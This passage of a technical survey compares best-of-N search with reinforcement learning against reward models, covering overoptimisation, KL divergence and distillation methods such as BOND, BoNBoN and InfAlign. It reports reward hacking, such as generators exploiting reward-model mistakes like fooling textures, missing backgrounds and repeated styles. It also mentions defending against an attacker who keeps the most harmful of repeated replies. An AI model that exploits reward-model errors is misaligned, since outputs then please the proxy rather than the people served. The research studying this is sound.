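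The evidence that these methods prevent performance from falling at large N is much stronger than the evidence that they raise peak performance. The clearest case of a higher peak is on GSM8K, where the caution penalty added 3.3 points. Many other comparisons use the same large N for both methods, so a smaller N might give plain best-of-N the same benefit. For example, Khalaf and colleagues simulated a proxy that was wrong about the top 5% of responses. From about N = 50, soft best-of-N with the best temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N with the same number of candidates. Part of that advantage would disappear if best-of-N used fewer candidates.

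Preventing the fall is still useful if N has to change, for instance because a service has more spare hardware at night. With a suitable M or β, the operator can raise N without tuning again. But finding a suitable M or β requires the same knowledge of the reward model's errors as finding a suitable N. Someone with enough labels to tune M could tune N instead. In the example with the fooling pictures, they would then need about 80 candidates instead of 1,000 for nearly the same quality.

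The limits on search pressure also require independent candidates, so they don't apply to evolutionary search. A corrected score can be used with any search method, but a strong search may find outputs that exploit the correction too.

### Mistakes on ordinary outputs

None of these methods can correct a mistake that the reward model makes confidently on outputs the generator often produces. Suppose the texture that fools the reward model appears in one picture in 50 instead of one in 1,000. The top 1/64 of a large pool then consists almost entirely of pictures with that texture, so Sriraman and Block's rule nearly always returns one. Plain best-of-64 returns one 73% of the time.

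The caution penalty doesn't help either, because that texture is common in the ordinary pictures used to train its network. Reward models trained on similar comparisons are likely to share the mistake, so an ensemble of them may not reveal it. The preference scorers' bias towards attractive faces is one such mistake, since attractive faces are common in generated pictures.

Measuring true quality can expose such a mistake, provided the measurements don't share the same bias. HedgeTune or Safe Improvement would then lead to a small N or no selection, which avoids the harm but gives up the benefit of searching. If the judge that supplies the labels also favours attractive faces, measured quality will keep rising with N, and both methods will lead to a larger N.

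## When is it better to train the generator on the reward instead?

Training usually takes less compute than search when a service answers many requests, needs one output for each, and seldom changes its reward model, because training is done once while search generates N outputs for every request. Search suits small numbers of requests, rewards that change often, and generators whose weights the user cannot alter, since it leaves the generator unchanged. When preferences change, best-of-N needs only a new reward model, but a trained generator needs retraining, as *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out.

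### A break-even calculation

Suppose a picture takes one second to generate on a GPU and 0.05 seconds to score. Best-of-16 then takes 16.8 GPU-seconds per request, which is 15.8 more than a single picture from a trained generator. If training takes 2,000 GPU-hours, or 7.2 million GPU-seconds, it pays for itself after about 456,000 requests. (All these costs are invented.)

At 10,000 requests a day, best-of-16 takes 46 days to add as much compute as one round of training. A company that updates its reward model every month would use less compute with search, because a month of best-of-16 adds about 1,300 GPU-hours and each round of training takes 2,000.

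The calculation assumes that one output from the trained generator is as good as the best of 16 from the original. If it is only as good as the best of four, the fair comparison is with best-of-4, which adds 3.2 GPU-seconds per request. The trained generator must then serve 2.25 million requests to save as much GPU time as its training used.

### The same reward models, searched and trained on

Gao and colleagues used the same proxy reward models for best-of-N and for reinforcement learning, and again measured true quality with a gold reward model. They trained the generator with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the generator. The gold score followed this formula, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator:

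R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The formula can't hold for very small d because its slope is infinite at d = 0. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With the invented values α = 0.4 and β = 0.15, the peak gain is 0.79 at a KL divergence of 28 nats. The earlier best-of-N example reached almost the same peak gain, 0.80, at 4 nats. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, both the improvement and the later decline took far more KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-N.

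The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy reward. At first, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy reward than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher. The higher peak favours training if the developer can tell when to stop. The researchers mostly used default PPO settings and caution that other settings might give different trends.

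### Why KL divergence cannot compare the two

Best-of-N chooses once among complete outputs, so its KL divergence grows only with log N. Reinforcement learning updates the generator repeatedly, with each update building on the last. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates.

Some of that divergence may have nothing to do with the reward. Suppose a language model begins 1% of its replies with "Certainly", and training makes it begin every reply that way but changes nothing else. The KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats, about the same as for best-of-270. If the word doesn't affect the reward model's score, this change involves no search pressure. The earlier example with enormous reward errors shows the opposite problem, a high proxy reward with very little divergence.

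Estimates of the KL divergence can also miss changes that readers would notice. Gui and colleagues found that some models fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation (DPO) or its variant IPO, which learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, wrote replies nearly twice as long as the original model's. The estimated divergence did not reflect this difference well.

### Training a generator to imitate best-of-N

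A developer who likes the outputs of best-of-N can train the generator to match their distribution, p_N, because p_N is the kind of tilted distribution that reinforcement learning trains toward.

Let q be the distribution of the generator being trained, and p_N the distribution of best-of-N outputs. The KL divergence between them can be measured in two directions. KL(p_N ‖ q) averages over best-of-N outputs and is large when q rarely produces some of them. Minimising it alone can spread q too widely. KL(q ‖ p_N) averages over the trained generator's own outputs and is large when best-of-N would rarely return them. Minimising this one alone can make the generator's outputs too similar.

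*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains the generator to match the best-of-N distribution by minimising the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted sum of the forward and backward KL divergences. To avoid drawing many candidates per prompt, it trains the generator to imitate best-of-2 repeatedly. The best of two outputs from a generator that already matches best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4 from the original, and ten rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,024.

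One practical way to train the generator to imitate best-of-N is to compare it with a slowly updated copy of itself. For each prompt, the method draws two outputs from the copy and one from the generator. It trains the generator to imitate the better of the copy's two outputs, and penalises it by log 16 if its own output scores below both. An output that ranks at the median of the copy's outputs scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is log 2, which matches the log-rank reward that defines best-of-N. On Google's Gemma 7B, this method reached a higher reward for the same KL divergence than REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, did at any of four KL penalty strengths. Google used the method to train the Gemma 1.1 models.

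Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, minimise only KL(q from p_N). A simplified version of their objective is to maximise

(N − 1) · average of log F(y) − KL(q from p)

where F(y) is the rank of output y under the original generator p. The software estimates the ranks before training starts, by scoring a fixed number of outputs for each prompt. N is then just a number in the formula, so a larger N costs nothing extra. In a small test with GPT-2, 32 outputs per prompt gave competitive results, and preparing them took ten minutes on one GPU.

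Amini and colleagues trained generators to summarise Reddit posts using one reward model, then graded the summaries with another more than twice as large. True best-of-100 had the highest win rate at every sampling temperature. Their distillation method recovered only part of the gain from search, but it came closest to best-of-100 among the trained generators. It beat ordinary PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 but not at higher ones.

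BoNBoN, by Gui and colleagues, draws eight replies per prompt and trains on the best and the worst. One part of its loss is the negative log-probability of the best reply. The other part is the squared difference between a target and how far training has raised the log-ratio of the best reply's probability to the worst's. For exact best-of-N, the average increase is

(N − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1))

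which is 18.2 nats for N = 8. Each part has a weakness when used alone. Imitating the winners improved the model only slightly, while the ratio can reach its target even if both replies become less likely, and the probability then tended to go to very long replies. Together they achieved a win rate of about 85% with little change in length. Exact best-of-8 would achieve 89%. The ranker that chose the training replies also measured this win rate, so the result shows successful imitation rather than better replies.

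Each of these methods did best in its own developers' experiments. Amini and colleagues, for example, trained models to write film reviews with positive sentiment. Of the models with the best trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence, 50% were trained with their own method, 42% with DPO, and 4% each with BoNBoN and PPO.

### Alternating search and training for images

In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) present DAV, a method that searches for high-scoring pictures with the current generator, trains the generator to imitate them, and then searches again with the improved generator. When they instead took all the training pictures from searches with the original generator, the aesthetic score did not rise.

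The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, 40 prompts naming animals, and the LAION aesthetic score as the reward. DDPO is a reinforcement learning method, and DRaFT backpropagates the reward's gradient through the generator. The tempered sampler is the particle method of Kim, Kim and Park described earlier.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
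| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Tempered sampler, no training | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with a KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAV, then search | 9.18 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| DAV with a KL penalty, then search | 8.66 | 0.58 | 1.14 |

A single picture from the DAV generator scored higher than the pictures the tempered sampler drew from the original generator, but only the sampler kept the original's diversity. DAV also kept ImageReward, which the training didn't use, at about its starting level. DDPO and DRaFT lowered it, even though the researchers stopped both before their pictures visibly collapsed. However, the ImageReward scores for DDPO and DRaFT varied widely between runs, and the test used only 40 animal prompts.

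Searching after training raised the aesthetic score further. Ma, Tong and colleagues also combined the two methods, and choosing from 32 candidates raised the PickScore of a preference-tuned Stable Diffusion XL from 22.54 to 23.54. PickScore was one of the three scorers that guided the selection, so the gain measures how much proxy reward was still available after training, not how much people would like the pictures.

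*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reuses part of the training system for search. Its reinforcement learning method trains a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from a half-finished picture. During generation, the critic's gradient steers the picture towards a higher predicted reward.

They compared this guidance with best-of-N and sequential Monte Carlo on generators they had already trained, using the preference scorer HPSv2.1. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a single guided picture scored higher than the best-of-N winner. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it scored lower than best-of-N but higher than sequential Monte Carlo. Selecting the best of several guided pictures scored highest on both models. A guided picture should take considerably more compute than an unguided one, because the critic is a modified copy of the generator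 and guidance uses its gradient at every step.

### Training for later selection

If a service will run best-of-4 after training, training for the best single outputs may produce the wrong generator. Suppose generator A always produces outputs at the 80th percentile of the original generator's scores, while generator B produces outputs at the 99th percentile half the time and at the 50th the other half. In single comparisons with the original, A wins 80% of the time and B wins 74.5%. When all three generators use best-of-4, A wins 41% of the time and B wins 90%. A does worse than before because its four outputs all score the same, while the best of the original's four often scores higher.

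Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, prove that ordinary reinforcement learning can find the best generator for any such procedure if the developer transforms the reward correctly. Their practical method has three steps:

1. Convert each score to a rank u between 0 and 1, by comparing it with 100 outputs from the original generator for the same prompt.
2. Replace the rank with e^(10u).
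3. Train with PPO on the result, with the usual KL penalty.

The transformation makes moving from the 90th percentile to the top worth about 94 times as much as moving from the bottom to the median. That suits best-of-4, where mediocre outputs matter little as long as one of the four is excellent. The gentler e^(5u) worked better for best-of-2, where a mediocre output is more likely to be selected.

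Balashankar and colleagues graded the results with a larger reward model that agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time. Their method beat others including BOND, BoNBoN and IPO, raising the best-of-4 win rate over the best existing method by up to 3% for helpful dialogue and up to 8% for summaries. They also trained a model to resist an attacker who asks repeatedly and keeps the most harmful reply. Because the worst replies matter here, not the best, they used −e^(−10u), which mainly penalises the worst outputs. This raised the win rate under such attacks by up to 5%.

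Converting scores to ranks also reduced reward hacking in tests. But e^(10u) puts most of the weight on the highest-scoring outputs, where rare mistakes by the reward model do the most harm.

### Does the generator learn the reward model's mistakes?

A generator trained to imitate best-of-N exactly would reproduce the reward model's mistakes as often as best-of-N does. In the earlier example, a generator trained to match best-of-16 would produce the fooling texture in 1.6% of its single pictures, compared with 0.1% for the original. Running best-of-16 on the trained generator with the same reward model is equivalent to running best-of-256 on the original, which returns the texture 23% of the time. A value of N that was safe before training may therefore be too large afterwards.

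Imitation is inexact in practice, and there is little direct evidence on how it changes these mistakes. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that their rank-based reward is less prone to hacking than an ordinary reward, because it does not use score sizes and mainly discourages bad outputs. They did not test this, and they warn that too large an N will still cause overoptimisation. In Amini and colleagues' summarisation test, the gains at N = 100 also appeared under a second reward model. However, both reward models were built for the same task, so they may have some of the same flaws, and Amini and colleagues did not vary N in this test to look for a decline.

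Liang and colleagues saw clear reward hacking when they trained directly on the reward. Training on GenEval scores produced pictures with the right objects but missing or simplified backgrounds. Training on preference scores led to recurring styles and colours. Adding a preference score to GenEval delayed the hacking and made it less severe, but it could still dominate in long runs.

A KL penalty didn't solve the problem either. Liang and colleagues found that it slowed the rise in reward, but the pictures had similar faults when runs with and without it reached similar rewards. Gao and colleagues had found the same with text. For a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold score, so it affected quality in the same way as stopping earlier. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Liang and colleagues still recommend early stopping as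 a safeguard, which requires someone to check the pictures for faults that the reward doesn't measure.
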